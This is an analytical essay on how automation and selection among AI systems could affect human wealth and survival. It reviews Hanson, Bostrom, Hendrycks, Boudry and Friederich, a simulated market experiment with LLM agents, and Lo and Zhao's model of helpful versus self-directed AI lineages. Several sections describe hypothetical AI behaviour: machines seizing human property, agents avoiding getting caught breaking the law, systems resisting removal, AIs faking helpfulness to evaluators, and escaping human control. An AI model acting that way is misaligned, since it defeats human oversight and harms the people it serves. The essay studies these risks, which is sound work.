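The best-known account of humans living off their property is the economist Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016). Hanson supposes that uploads, which he calls ems, are the first machines to match people at work. An employer could train one upload for a job and copy it a million times. The world economy might then double in size every few weeks.

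In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson said that all humans would quickly have to retire, though collectively they would be rich and get richer fast. Uploads' wages would barely cover the cost of their existence, as in Moravec's market. Most uploads would be copies of the few hundred most productive people, typically running at a thousand times human speed. They would gather in a few very dense cities and leave the rest of the Earth to humans, "at least for a while". The era might last only a year or two, and Hanson did not claim to know what would follow.

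The economist Bryan Caplan thought Hanson had undersold the good news. In an Econlib post (2016), he objected to describing these humans as marginalised, writing that nobody would use that word for foragers and subsistence farmers if they owned 90 per cent of the industrial world's assets. Another Econlib post (2016) called it bizarre for Hanson to say that very little happens to humans when they become wealthy people of leisure almost overnight.

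Humans can be rich collectively while many own nothing. Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42 per cent held no shares in 2022. The poorer half keep about half of their wealth in housing, which would contribute little to an automated economy. Hanson advised everyone to have assets or insurance before the change to such an economy begins, because it could then take less than five years.

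Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect most people to prosper even as wages collapse. They wrote it for Mechanize, a company whose stated goal is to automate all work as soon as possible. They compare humanity's future to Qatar, where migrants make up about 94 per cent of the workforce and the minimum pension for citizens is over $5,700 a month. They calculate that if American output and tax revenue both grew tenfold, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay each adult more than $150,000 a year. People with almost no capital might starve, but Barnett and colleagues consider this unlikely in rich democracies, where social spending has grown for a century.

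Those trends come from countries whose governments needed their people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Qatar's citizens also control the state that decides which migrants may enter and stay. Human retirees would be as secure as those citizens only if they kept comparable power over the machines.

### Falling behind while growing richer

Automation could also remove a force that has limited inequality. Trammell and Patel explain that extra capital has so far been limited by the number of workers available to use it, since a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. As capital accumulated, returns on it fell and wages rose. If robots can supply the labor, owners could keep reinvesting without driving down their returns. People who save more, or earn more on their savings, would then keep pulling ahead. Large investors often earn more because they can hire better managers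 and buy into private firms that are closed to small savers.

Trammell and Patel apply this reasoning to rich and poor humans. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that it applies even more strongly to machines if the law lets them own property. Machines told to seek the best returns would get them, so machines would end up with nearly all the capital.

Suppose that humans and machines start with equal wealth, and machine-owned wealth grows by 12 per cent a year while human-owned wealth grows by 10 per cent. The ratio of human to machine wealth halves about every 38 years and reaches one in a million after about 770 years (ln(1,000,000) / ln(1.12/1.10)). This could happen even if both earned 12 per cent on their investments, if humans spent part of the return on living and machines reinvested everything.

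Over the same 770 years, human wealth multiplies by about 10^32. Physical limits would almost certainly stop growth before then, so the calculation illustrates a mechanism and is not a forecast. At growth rates of 1.2 and 1 per cent, the same decline would take about 7,000 years.

Falling behind in this way is harmless if industry can supply whatever people need at a steady price. Someone with a comfortable home and good medical care loses nothing when a machine acquires another galaxy. Mowshowitz says he would happily accept a thousand times his present wealth and an end to ageing, even if others owned galaxies.

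People's shrinking share of total wealth is fatal if they must buy something in fixed supply whose price rises with that total, because their share then determines how much they can buy. In the extreme case where land accounts for all wealth and humans have to buy the land that feeds them, eight billion people could afford about 150 square kilometres between them after 770 years, or about a third of a sheet of A4 paper each.

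Trouble would begin much earlier. Feeding eight billion people takes about 0.27 per cent of the Earth's land, at the 50 square metres of wholly edible crops per person calculated in the previous section. In the extreme case, humans could no longer afford that land after about 330 years. If land made up a twentieth of all wealth, they would have about 500 years. Trammell and Patel put natural resources at about 5 per cent of world income today, and expect the figure to approach 100 per cent if solar panels and robot factories fill the world. People could therefore grow richer for centuries before the danger became obvious. A fixed supply of energy would have the same effect.

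People who already own enough land to live on get richer when its price rises, and they can eat what they grow even if they couldn't afford to buy the land today. Those who rent, those who have to buy, and those who sell are at risk. If a family exchanged its farm for shares growing at 10 per cent a year and land prices rose faster, the family would be less able to buy the farm back each year, and without wages it couldn't earn the difference.

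### Whether property rights would hold

All this assumes that human ownership will still be respected. Yudkowsky, in a comment Mowshowitz quotes, compares a human claim to own such a world to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card in crayon and waving it at the sea. Mowshowitz also doubts that today's property rights would survive superintelligence.

One proposal, which Mowshowitz attributes to Guive Assadi, is to let machines own property so that they have a stake in the legal system. A machine that relied on contracts with thousands of others might avoid weakening the rules that protected its own holdings. Mowshowitz replies that machines could cooperate to take human property while still respecting each other's. He says this has often happened to groups that lost power but kept a large share of the wealth.

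People have often taken others' property while keeping property rights for themselves. Between 1536 and 1540, Henry VIII closed the English monasteries, took their land and sold much of it to landowners whose own titles remained secure. In 1972, Idi Amin gave most of Uganda's Asian residents 90 days to leave, and his government handed their businesses to its supporters. In the United States, Native American tribes held about 138 million acres in 1887 and about 48 million in 1934. Much of the loss came from a law that split reservations into private plots and opened the "surplus" to settlers.

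Yudkowsky uses the dispossession of Native Americans to show the limits of trade. Their labour was not necessarily worth more to Europeans than their land, so Europeans could gain more by taking the land than by trading with the people on it. Similarly, a machine might get more from the sunlight that feeds a human than from anything the human could sell.

Rich countries generally protect the property of retired people, young children and the very ill, who could not defend it by force. Workers have a selfish reason to support this, since they expect to be old one day. Machines would not expect to become human, but Hanson's uploads might still share this interest, because the longer-lived ones retire to a slower speed after working for perhaps a century as they experience it. If they lived on savings, a precedent for robbing retirees would threaten them too.

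In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec proposed building respect for the law into machines. Companies run by machines would have corporate law and human rights at the core of their motivation, along with clauses requiring them to act together against any company that broke the rules. He also thought reputation would favour honesty, since immortal machines could remember how billions of others had behaved. But this explains honesty between machines better than honesty towards humans, who would have little to offer as trading partners. Moravec expected the built-in laws to become less important in space, where there would be no human voters and machines would redesign themselves.

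Caplan also argued in a short assessment on Econlib (2016) that even a small risk of conflict in each upload generation adds up, because uploads that live through years in a single day go through many generations in one human lifetime. If a generation lasts 25 years as each group experiences time, uploads run a thousand times faster, and each upload generation has a 0.1 per cent chance of turning on the humans, the total risk is about 63 per cent over one human generation and about 8 per cent over the two years that Hanson's era might last. The calculation treats each generation's risk as independent, which may be wrong if a peaceful tradition persists. Caplan's warning applied only to machines with human-like psychology. He expected humans to stay in charge if the machines were more like obedient robots.

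### Taxes and guaranteed shares

Secure property rights don't help people who own no property. Moravec reported that James Albus, a government automation specialist, proposed in the early 1980s to give every citizen stock in trusts that owned automated industries. Moravec himself suggested taxing robot companies to pay for pensions, and gradually lowering the retirement age "towards birth". Restrepo mentions a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing the returns.

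Mowshowitz claims that a very small tax would be enough to support everyone, and the earlier arithmetic supports this. Suppose that a government transfers 0.1 per cent of machine-owned wealth to humans each year and the growth rates of 12 and 10 per cent otherwise stay the same. The human share of wealth then settles at 5 per cent instead of falling towards zero, because at that point the transfers make up for the slower growth of human wealth. Even in the extreme case where land accounts for all wealth, keeping the 0.27 per cent needed for food would take an annual tax of about $54 on every million dollars of machine-owned wealth.

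Collecting the tax might be harder than affording it. Trammell and Patel favour a steep, progressive tax on capital, but warn that owners can direct new investment elsewhere. If capital earns 5 per cent a year, a low-tax country has twice as much of it as a high-tax one after about a decade of redirected investment. At 100 per cent, this takes no more than a year. International waters and outer space might offer tax-free sites. A tax on capital would also slow growth more than it does today, because growth would depend on saving. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, complains that the debate conflates several questions, including how easily machines replace workers, how much returns differ and who ends up paying a tax.

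Land cannot move abroad, which makes it easier to tax. Trammell and Patel think a tax on natural resources would raise too little to limit inequality, because it cannot exceed the income those resources earn. Keeping people fed is a smaller aim than limiting inequality, and the revenue would grow as land became scarce, which is when people without land would need it most. If each person received an equal share of all land rents, that payment would rise with the cost of renting land, which would outpace dividends growing at 10 per cent.

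Such a guarantee would last longer if nobody could sell it. Under Albus's plan, as Moravec describes it, people who squandered their birthright could work for others, but they could not support themselves that way once human work no longer paid. Trammell and Patel suggest that governments might have to cap how quickly people spend their assets, to stop them from using up what their descendants will depend on. If the human population grew, a fixed share of the rents would also have to support more people.

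All of these schemes need a government able and willing to enforce them against the machines' owners or the machines themselves. Moravec counted the vote among the very few advantages humans would keep. If voting no longer affected what governments did, people without capital would have nothing to bargain with, and Mowshowitz argues that any support they still received would be charity.

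## What natural selection among machine minds would favour

Taxes and property laws protect people only as long as those who enforce them want to keep doing so. Competition could change who the enforcers are. Kinds of mind that make more copies of themselves will gradually make up more of the population, even if nobody plans this or dislikes humans. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) worked out where this process might lead. He thought nobody had good grounds to dismiss the outcome, though he did not predict it.

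Bostrom argued against the "Panglossian" view, named after the incurable optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*. On this view, evolution and then technology have produced consciousness, knowledge and rising living standards, so people can trust them to continue in the same direction. Bostrom replied that the record would look equally good if life's prospects were terrible. Suppose that on 99.9 per cent of the planets where life arises, it dies out before anyone there can wonder about its prospects. Everyone who does wonder would still live on one of the remaining planets and look back on an unbroken run of success. Even if progress so far was nearly inevitable, the conditions behind it may be temporary. For similar reasons, Bostrom later preferred the neutral term "technological development" to "progress".

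### Growth by copying

One of those conditions is that people do not try to have as many descendants as they can. A man with that aim would donate to as many sperm banks as possible, and hardly anyone does. Couples in rich countries often have far fewer children than they could support. Bostrom calls this an evolutionary disequilibrium, because human desires evolved in circumstances that no longer exist. If technology and society stayed as they are, he would expect people to evolve a direct desire for descendants or an aversion to birth control. Cultural change might increase family size sooner than biological evolution would. He cites the Hutterites, a religious community that opposes birth control, whose women had nine children on average.

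Biology also limits how fast people can reproduce, since a couple can produce only about one child a year. Uploads could copy themselves like any other software, and Bostrom thought a population of them might double in days or less. Average incomes have risen over the past two centuries because the economy has grown faster than the population, but no economy could keep up with a population that doubled that quickly.

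Expanding into space would relieve scarcity only temporarily. If a civilisation expands in every direction at the speed of light, the volume it has reached grows with the cube of time, while a population that keeps doubling grows exponentially. Suppose resources are evenly spread and the population doubles every year. Between the tenth and twentieth years of expansion, the volume grows eightfold and the population 1,024-fold, so each mind's share falls to 1/128 of its earlier size. Slower copying only delays this. If the population doubled once a century, the same fall would occur between the thousandth and two-thousandth years.

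Unless something restrained copying, average income would fall until few minds could afford another copy. A government that guaranteed every upload a minimum income and let uploads copy themselves freely would soon go bankrupt. Any scheme that gives each person an equal share of land rents would therefore need a law defining who counts as a person and limiting how many copies anyone may make.

Most uploads might not want copies of themselves, but a small minority who did could eventually outnumber them. Suppose one mind in a million, in a population of fixed size, belongs to a type that leaves 10 per cent more copies per generation than the rest. That type makes up half the population after about 145 generations, which is some 3,600 years with human generations of 25 years but less than three years if a generation lasts a week.

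### Outsourced minds and endless work

In the scenario Bostrom calls "The Mindless Outsourcers", some people upload their minds and make many copies. Researchers then learn to divide minds into modules, such as one for arithmetic and one for language, and to connect modules that came from different people. Modules built to a common standard work together more easily and earn more, so standards spread. An upload that needs its accounts done rents an arithmetic module and stops maintaining its own skill at arithmetic. Later it rents a language module to put its thoughts into words, and an executive module to examine its goals and manage its affairs. Uploads that keep doing these tasks themselves lose ground to more efficient rivals. The economy may end up consisting of single modules and vast colonies of modules, with nothing that resembles a person.

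Such a society could be richer and cleverer than any before it, but if nothing in it were conscious, nobody would benefit. Bostrom considers this a catastrophe, although he sees no fundamental moral difference between a mind made of neurons and one made of silicon.

The scenario requires that dividing up a mind makes it more efficient. Bostrom admits that the modules may have to fit each other so closely that the best unit is still roughly a human mind. Companies similarly keep some services in-house because finding suppliers and writing contracts costs money. He argues only that, although the human mind may be the best design for neurons inside a skull, a different design could be best once anyone can copy modules at will and link them with fast connections.

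The scenario also requires that the resulting systems are not conscious. Bostrom relies on the common assumption that companies, states and separate parts of a brain have no experiences of their own. No accepted theory of consciousness establishes whether the same would be true of a colony of modules.

His other scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", does not need that assumption, because the workers stay conscious. People enjoy humour, love, games, art, dancing, friendship and parenting because these tastes and abilities helped their ancestors to reproduce. In a later economy, the fittest worker might be one that does only intense, repetitive work to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. Workers who took time off would earn less and make fewer copies, so the taste for leisure would become rarer even if nobody suppressed it. Curiosity and play might still be useful in jobs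 that require invention, so drudgery might not take over completely, but selection would preserve only as much play as the work required.

### Play and art as signals

Seemingly useless traits and behaviour have survived natural selection before. An extravagant tail is a burden that only a healthy peacock can bear, so peahens evolved to prefer males that have one. Dancing, poetry and expensive parties may have lasted because they are hard-to-fake signals of health, wealth or good allies. Perhaps machine minds would need such signals too.

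Bostrom could not rule this out, but he had several doubts. Many displays in nature serve to attract mates, and uploads that copy themselves do not need mates. Advanced minds might also have more efficient ways to prove their qualities. A bank deciding on a loan already relies more on statements and ownership certificates than on the applicant's Rolex. An auditor who could inspect a mind directly would make most displays unnecessary.

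Even if costly signals survived, they might not be worth having. Bostrom wrote that future signals might be like the nightingale's song or more like a toad's croak. At the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl, in the American Northwest, for example, rival chiefs publicly destroyed great quantities of wealth.

### A singleton that changes what is rewarded

Bostrom calls conscious beings who keep interests beyond work "eudaemonic agents", from the Greek word for flourishing. They could lose everything and die out, or they could keep their numbers while their share of the world's wealth shrank towards zero. Bostrom calls the second outcome a disaster too, because their competitors would have used up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported better lives.

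He rejects the idea that the winners would deserve their victory because they were fitter. A plague that killed every mammal would have proved fitter than mammals, but that would not make the outcome good.

One way to avoid these outcomes would be to stop purely competitive minds from appearing. Uploads could prevent accidental mutations by checking each copy against the original before running it. But new kinds of mind could arise through learning, enhancement or new combinations of modules, and preventing that might require a society that allowed no change. Even without such changes, some people alive today would happily copy themselves and give up leisure if they could.

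Bostrom therefore proposes changing what is rewarded. Taxing outsourcing and subsidising eudaemonic minds would still allow outsourcing where it helps most, whereas a ban would be crude and expensive. Other kinds of mind could continue wherever they were harmless or useful. Non-conscious robots might own property and still leave eudaemonic agents better off, if they increased total wealth by more than they took.

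He doubts that a free market would do this unaided. Powerful competitors might steal property or influence governments to change the law in their favour. The values of eudaemonic agents or their descendants could also drift over time. Finally, the survival of these agents is what economists call a public good. Millions might want it, but each would see that their own contribution hardly mattered and spend the money on something else.

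A single country could not solve the problem either. If it taxed its most productive agents to support the others, it would grow more slowly than countries that did not, and selection would operate between countries. Governments that foresaw this might drop their subsidies before anyone overtook them. Only a singleton could accept lower productivity forever, because it has no outside rivals. To hold distant colonies together, it could give every coloniser a basic desire to obey its laws and to pass that desire on. It could also postpone settling space until it had the technology to do this.

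### Tyranny, head starts and fixed goals

Bostrom concedes that a singleton would increase the risk of an oppressive regime becoming global and permanent. The powers a singleton would need to control evolution would also make a tyrannical one almost impossible to remove. He points out that it could do very little most of the time and step in only when a development threatened its constitution, but somebody would still have to decide what counted as a threat. Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how likely his scenarios are, and he gives no probability for them.

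A partial alliance may have better chances than he suggests. His argument compares growth rates, but a newcomer also needs somewhere to grow. At the growth rates of 12 and 10 per cent used in the previous section, a rival with a millionth of an alliance's wealth would need about 770 years to catch up. In that time the alliance could refuse to sell it land, or attack it while it was tiny. A head start could also help. If a fleet leaves ten years before its rivals and travels at almost the speed of light, the rivals cannot overtake it, however efficient they are. But an alliance that stays united and polices all newcomers for centuries is already close to a singleton. A head start also does not prevent competition among the early fleet's own descendants.

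Bostrom considers how an alliance might survive a general war over resources. If advanced minds could permanently commit themselves to an alliance and prove their commitment, some eudaemonic agents might negotiate a safe place in the winning coalition. That coalition would in effect be a singleton, and Bostrom would rather create one without the war.

Agents that can fix their own goals raise a different difficulty. The Price equation, a general formula from evolutionary theory, helps to separate the cases:

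Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × Δz)/w̄

Here z measures some trait of an agent, such as its love of leisure, and w is the number of copies it leaves. A bar over a letter means the average. The term on the left is the change in the average trait from one generation to the next. Cov(w, z) is the covariance between the number of copies and the trait, which is negative if leisure-loving agents leave fewer copies. The last term is the average difference in the trait between agents and their copies (Δz), weighted by the number of copies.

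If agents copy their goals exactly, the last term is zero. If they also all care equally about leisure, the covariance is zero, and selection can't change the trait. But if some agents care less about leisure and leave more copies, exact copying preserves their advantage in every generation. Fixing goals would therefore protect what people value only if nearly every agent already shared those values, or if something stopped the exceptions from multiplying.

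An agent that plans ahead could also avoid being selected against by postponing what it enjoys. One that loved music might work as hard as an agent that cared only about work for a thousand years, leaving just as many copies in that time, and enjoy music afterwards. Bostrom briefly mentions this possibility, but notes that such survivors might have to keep their inclinations "perpetually suppressed". The agent would get to enjoy music only if the competition eventually ended.

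### Competition among AI developers

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) brought the argument much closer to the present, because it does not depend on uploads or space travel. Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. AI systems differ in their goals and abilities. Developers base new ones on old code, data and designs, and customers adopt some far more widely than others.

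Hendrycks imagines one company telling its AI agent never to break the law and another telling its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has more options, so it will tend to perform better, and other companies will copy it. Operators will also more readily switch off a system that is easy to remove than one their business depends on. Systems that are hard to remove will therefore accumulate, whether or not any of them has survival as a goal.

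Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. He says that an AI that automates a job and leaves someone unemployed is often selfish in this sense. This broad definition makes it easier to show that selection favours selfish AI, but it also makes the conclusion less alarming than it sounds. It would take a further argument to show that systems that displace workers would also seize power.

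He also argues that the usual sources of cooperation in nature would not help humans much. Animals often help others that can return the favour, but if people had little to offer, AI systems would have little reason to help them, just as they would have little reason to trade with them. Animals also help their relatives. Under Hamilton's rule, such behaviour spreads when r × B > C, where r is how closely the two animals are related, B is the benefit to the relative and C is the cost to the helper. Between humans and AI systems, r would be about zero. AI systems might therefore cooperate well with each other and leave people out.

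As evidence that competition already erodes safety, Hendrycks compares Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, with modern systems. Engineers could inspect Deep Blue's rules, whereas modern systems learn for themselves, perform far better and are much harder to understand. The comparison shows that developers will give up transparency for performance, but not that their systems have become more selfish.

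Hendrycks's remedies partly resemble Bostrom's. He suggests an "AI Leviathan", an alliance of AI systems and humans that would restrain any system trying to take control. The alliance would fail if one system were stronger than all the others together, or if its AI members conspired against people. Humans could try to stay safe by making the machines artificially dependent on them, but Hendrycks expects the machines to evolve ways around this. He also wants companies and countries to cooperate closely enough to remove the competitive pressure.

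### Breeding and running wild

In *The Selfish Machine* (2025), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding also meets them, yet breeders have produced many meek and obedient dogs by stopping aggressive animals from reproducing. Blind selection in the wild tends to produce selfish creatures, while selection by people produces whatever they want, which may include fighting dogs or military AI. Biologists call a population domesticated when humans control its reproduction, and AI is domesticated by that standard, since GPT-5 did not arise from GPT-4 through competition in the wild.

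They add that AI engineers make large, planned changes and borrow ideas from unrelated systems, while natural selection mostly works through small changes passed from parent to offspring.

Hendrycks anticipated part of this reply in an appendix, arguing that people who choose AI systems under competitive pressure do not choose freely, because they must pick whatever keeps them in business. This is a good point, but competition can also reward safety when customers can see the danger. A deceptive AI may be harder to recognise than an aggressive dog. Hendrycks gives the example of Volkswagen, whose cars ran cleanly during emissions tests and polluted more on the road.

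Boudry and Friederich reply that this argument is circular, because an AI would hide its selfishness from testers only if it were already selfish. They are right about deliberate concealment, but if testers reject only the faults they can detect, the remaining faults will spread even if no system is trying to hide anything. This better explains why hidden faults might persist than why a desire for power would steadily grow, which Boudry and Friederich say nobody has given a compelling reason to expect.

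Later writers have developed both positions. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that AI tends to become submissive and flattering because people select it for usefulness, and that the danger is chatbots confirming unhealthy beliefs. Hendrycks also expected flattery, since appearing useful can sell a product as effectively as being useful. Boudry's Quillette article *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) accepts that selection works in computers just as it does in living things and reliably produces selfish and aggressive creatures.

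In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry also welcomed an "important new paper" by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, who warned in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that AI able to evolve might threaten humans. He replied in the same journal that such AI is "not yet a Darwinian threat". The three answered that the danger was too grave to leave to intuition.

### An experiment in a simulated market

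Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, thought theory could contribute only so much to this debate, so they let AI agents evolve. Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. The agents all used the same model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a task. In every round, the agents were given the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers, and each earned 100 units for submitting an answer, whether or not it was correct.

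One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer. The other had no penalty for mistakes but charged agents one unit for each token, or fragment of text, they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with one that used a reworded version of a profitable agent's prompt. The agents never learnt the payment rules and received no feedback, so they could not plan around the rules.

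| Condition | Correct answers, first to last round | Average tokens, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for mistakes | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Random replacement, no payments | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

The changes under random replacement were not statistically significant. In eight of the ten runs that charged for tokens, every agent left at the end descended from a single founder. Surviving prompts in that market included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

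Nobody rewarded wrong answers, but agents that wrote less to save money also skipped the working they needed to get the sum right. This closely resembles Bostrom's scenarios, in which selection could remove consciousness or leisure if it made a mind more expensive to run and no customer paid for it. However, Pilgrim and colleagues built selection into the experiment, changed only the prompts and chose a task in which they already knew that longer answers tend to be more accurate. Many real customers would also soon notice that nine answers in ten were wrong. The experiment shows that selection can destroy a quality nobody meant to remove, but not how often this would happen in a real market.

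### Who decides what gets copied

At present, the strongest selection pressure on advanced AI comes from training, according to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025). Training repeatedly adjusts a model to improve its score on an objective its developers chose. Interaction with other adaptive systems could strengthen this pressure, especially when the systems must compete or cooperate.

People may not keep control of selection among AI systems. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) considers systems that design their own successors, and expects humans to decide, at least initially, which lines of descent receive computing power. Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems copying themselves and competing for resources without human supervision would be a grave danger. Even then, they think, a system that redesigned itself might direct its own evolution with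 foresight, so blind selection would not take over. But its criteria might not include human welfare. If many such systems competed, each could also come under pressure, like Bostrom's countries, to abandon what it values because its rivals spend nothing on it. The pressure would be weaker if helping people also helped the machines to spread, a condition that *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) examines with a population model.

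## How long machines would depend on humans

### Butler's conjecture

Machines that need people have a reason to keep them alive. In June 1863 a New Zealand newspaper printed *Darwin among the Machines*, a letter in which Butler predicted that humans would become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. He expected the machines to "treat us kindly", because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build their successors. He wrote that if humanity disappeared, the machines would be at least as badly off as the British would be if every other animal in Britain died.

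Butler thought machines would depend completely on humans only until the machines could reproduce by themselves, and that people might well help them learn to, out of self-interest. He may not have meant the reassurance seriously, because the same letter ends by calling for the immediate destruction of every machine. An 1865 article in his *Canterbury Pieces* treats machines as extra human limbs, not as a rival species. His satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872) attributes the hope that machines will be kind to people willing to accept a "dishonourable" future.

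Even while machines depend on humans, that dependence is only a weak reason to expect them to treat humans well. Slave owners depended on slaves, and egg farmers depend on hens they keep in cages. Those who depend on a group have a reason to keep enough of its members alive and working, but the members can demand good treatment only if they can withhold their work when mistreated. This protection ends when the group is no longer needed, as it did for workhorses.

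### A model of helping and copying

Bostrom's selection scenarios mostly concern minds that no longer need biological humans. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, a November 2026 draft by Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao of MIT, covers an earlier period, when machines still need humans. It examines when selection would favour AI systems that help people.

The model divides AI systems into lineages, which are groups of copies that share a policy, such as one company's model family. Each copy either helps humans or is self-directed, putting all its resources into making more copies. Helping uses a fraction c of a copy's resources, and f is the fraction of the lineage's copies that help. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which lasts between three months and a year, so 25 to 120 of them fit into a human generation.

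In an ordinary generation, a self-directed copy leaves m copies and a helpful one leaves m × (1 − c). But with probability p, a shared failure, such as a flaw in common software or the loss of a power supply, hits every copy in the lineage at once. Each copy then leaves A copies through the lineage's own repairs, plus H more if humans restore it. Humans restore a helpful copy with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. If they restore every helpful copy and no self-directed ones, s = 1, and if they help at random, s = 1/2.

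Growth compounds, so a lineage's long-run success depends on the average logarithm of the factor by which it multiplies. A single factor of zero ends it, however fast it grew before. The long-run growth rate is

G(f) = p × ln[(1 − s) × H + A + f × r × H] + (1 − p) × ln[m × (1 − f × c)],

where r = 2s − 1 measures how strongly humans favour helpful copies. More helpful copies raise the first term, which covers failures, and lower the second, which covers ordinary generations. The growth rate is highest when the helpful share is

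f* = p/c − (1 − p) × (1 − s)/r − (1 − p) × (A/H)/r.

If this is below zero, the best share is zero, and if it is above one, the best share is one. The first term is the value of helping as insurance against failure. The second subtracts the help humans mistakenly give to copies that did nothing for them, and the third subtracts the lineage's ability to repair itself.

Suppose that a shared failure has a 5 per cent chance of striking in each generation, helping uses 10 per cent of a copy's resources, humans target perfectly and the lineage cannot repair itself. The best share of helpful copies is then 0.05/0.10, or one half, whether or not any copy wants to help. For example, let m = 2 and H = 1, and take 100 generations with five failures. A lineage that never helps doubles every generation until the first failure wipes it out. The half-helpful lineage ends up about 5 times as large as one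 in which every copy helps, and about 60 times as large as one in which only a tenth do.

If humans restore systems at random, selection never favours helpful machines, even if their help makes humanity richer and better at repairing machines. Lineages that did nothing for people would benefit just as much from the extra repairs, without the burden of helping. Butler overlooks the difference between machines that need humanity in general and a machine that will lose human help if it behaves badly.

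### How accurate people must be, and how helpless the machines

The next table shows the formula's results for different failure rates, with the cost of helping fixed at 10 per cent. The second column is for perfect targeting and no self-repair, the third for no self-repair alone, and the last for perfect targeting alone.

| Chance of a shared failure per generation | Largest helpful share | Accuracy (s) that humans must exceed for any copies to help | Self-repair relative to human repair (A/H) at which none help |
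|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 74% | 53% |
| 2% | 20% | 86% | 20% |
| 1% | 10% | 92% | 10% |

Humans could therefore lose their influence well before machines could do without them. In this model, that happens when machines can repair themselves well enough that human favour is no longer worth the effort of earning it. With a 2 per cent failure rate, helpfulness disappears once a lineage of machines can restore a fifth as many copies as humans can, even if people never make a mistake. Engineers who made shared failures rarer would also remove the machines' reason to help.

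Payment could replace insurance. If humans also reward helpful copies in ordinary times, with extra computing power or money worth a fraction B of a copy's output, selection favours a fully helpful lineage whenever r × B is at least c. At 95 per cent accuracy and a 10 per cent cost of helping, a reward of about 11 per cent is enough. The table's results exclude such rewards, so they probably understate people's influence today, when AI companies depend on paying customers. But people can reward machines only while they own something the machines or their operators want, and people's share of wealth might shrink.

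### How the influence wears away

A lineage could use some of its resources to repair itself. At 95 per cent accuracy and with H = 1, a copy that gives up a tenth of its output to help people gains 0.9 of a restored copy after a failure. If putting the same amount into its own repair systems gains more, the most successful lineage stops helping people altogether. Lo and Zhao find that this switch is sudden, whereas self-repair that uses no resources reduces helpfulness gradually.

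Growth in the AI population can also end helpfulness, without any new technology. If humans can restore only a fixed number of copies after each failure, each copy's share of that help (H) falls as the population grows, and the ratio A/H rises. With a 5 per cent failure rate and 95 per cent accuracy, helpfulness ends when the ratio reaches about 0.42. A population that started with a ratio of 0.1 would pass that point after growing fivefold. The loss is permanent if the lineage can keep growing without human repairs. Otherwise, failures reduce its numbers and helpfulness can return.

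The third weakness is that people must work to find out which systems really help and direct repairs to them. If everyone benefits equally, people who skip this work do slightly better than those who do it. The model treats careful targeting as an inherited habit, and selection eliminates it under these conditions. If some people target perfectly and the rest repair systems at random, with a 5 per cent failure rate and no self-repair, about 49 per cent of people must target before helping leaves any AI lineage better off. Careful targeting can survive if those who practise it keep enough of the benefit for themselves, but usually only once enough others already do it.

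This is the least convincing of the three mechanisms. Societies often pay for public goods through taxes, and a publicly funded inspectorate could evaluate AI systems without waiting for careful humans to become more common through inheritance. Selection among humans would also take many generations, and the machines would go through thousands of their own generations in that time.

People can also punish systems, because they currently decide which ones to deploy. Lo and Zhao consider a case in which helping puts a copy at a 10 per cent disadvantage, faking helpfulness at a 15 per cent disadvantage and escaping human control at a 20 per cent disadvantage, while evaluators misjudge one copy in ten. Real helpfulness is the best strategy if any copy judged self-directed loses between about 12 and 56 per cent of its offspring. Selfishness remains advantageous if the penalty is weaker, and faking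 becomes advantageous if it is stronger, because evaluators sometimes punish honest copies by mistake and a good fake avoids that risk.

Good behaviour that people enforce in AIs may not last once enforcement ends. In one scenario, controls end, humans help AIs at random, failures are rare, and helping humans leaves an AI with 5 per cent fewer successors. After 50 AI generations, or roughly one human generation, the ratio of fully helpful AIs to selfish ones falls to about 8 per cent of its starting value.

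### When the human population goes to zero

The machines might help people a little and still cause their extinction. In the model, the human population grows at the rate

g + E × [f × b − (1 − f) × d].

Here g is the growth rate without AI, b is the benefit to human growth from helpful activity, and d is the harm from self-directed activity. E is people's exposure to AI, which rises with the number of AI copies per person. If exposure has no upper limit, humans keep growing in the long run only if the helpful share is above d/(b + d). This threshold is one third when b is twice d. With a 2 per cent failure rate and a 10 per cent penalty for helping, selection never favours a helpful share above 20 per cent, which is below that threshold, so humans would eventually decline.

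Two conditions together drive the human population to zero with probability one. First, the helpful share must stay below the required level. Second, AI lineages must be able to grow without human repairs, and to do so faster than humans would grow without AI:

M × [p × ln(A) + (1 − p) × ln(m)] > g,

where M is the number of AI generations in a human one. Lineages that can repair themselves reasonably well would meet the second condition easily. If they replace half their copies after a failure and grow by 50 per cent in ordinary generations, and failures strike one generation in twenty, they grow by about 42 per cent per AI generation on average. Machines per person then increase without limit, and so does the harm, up to whatever maximum exposure allows. Dilution or free riding can start the decline by removing helpfulness entirely.

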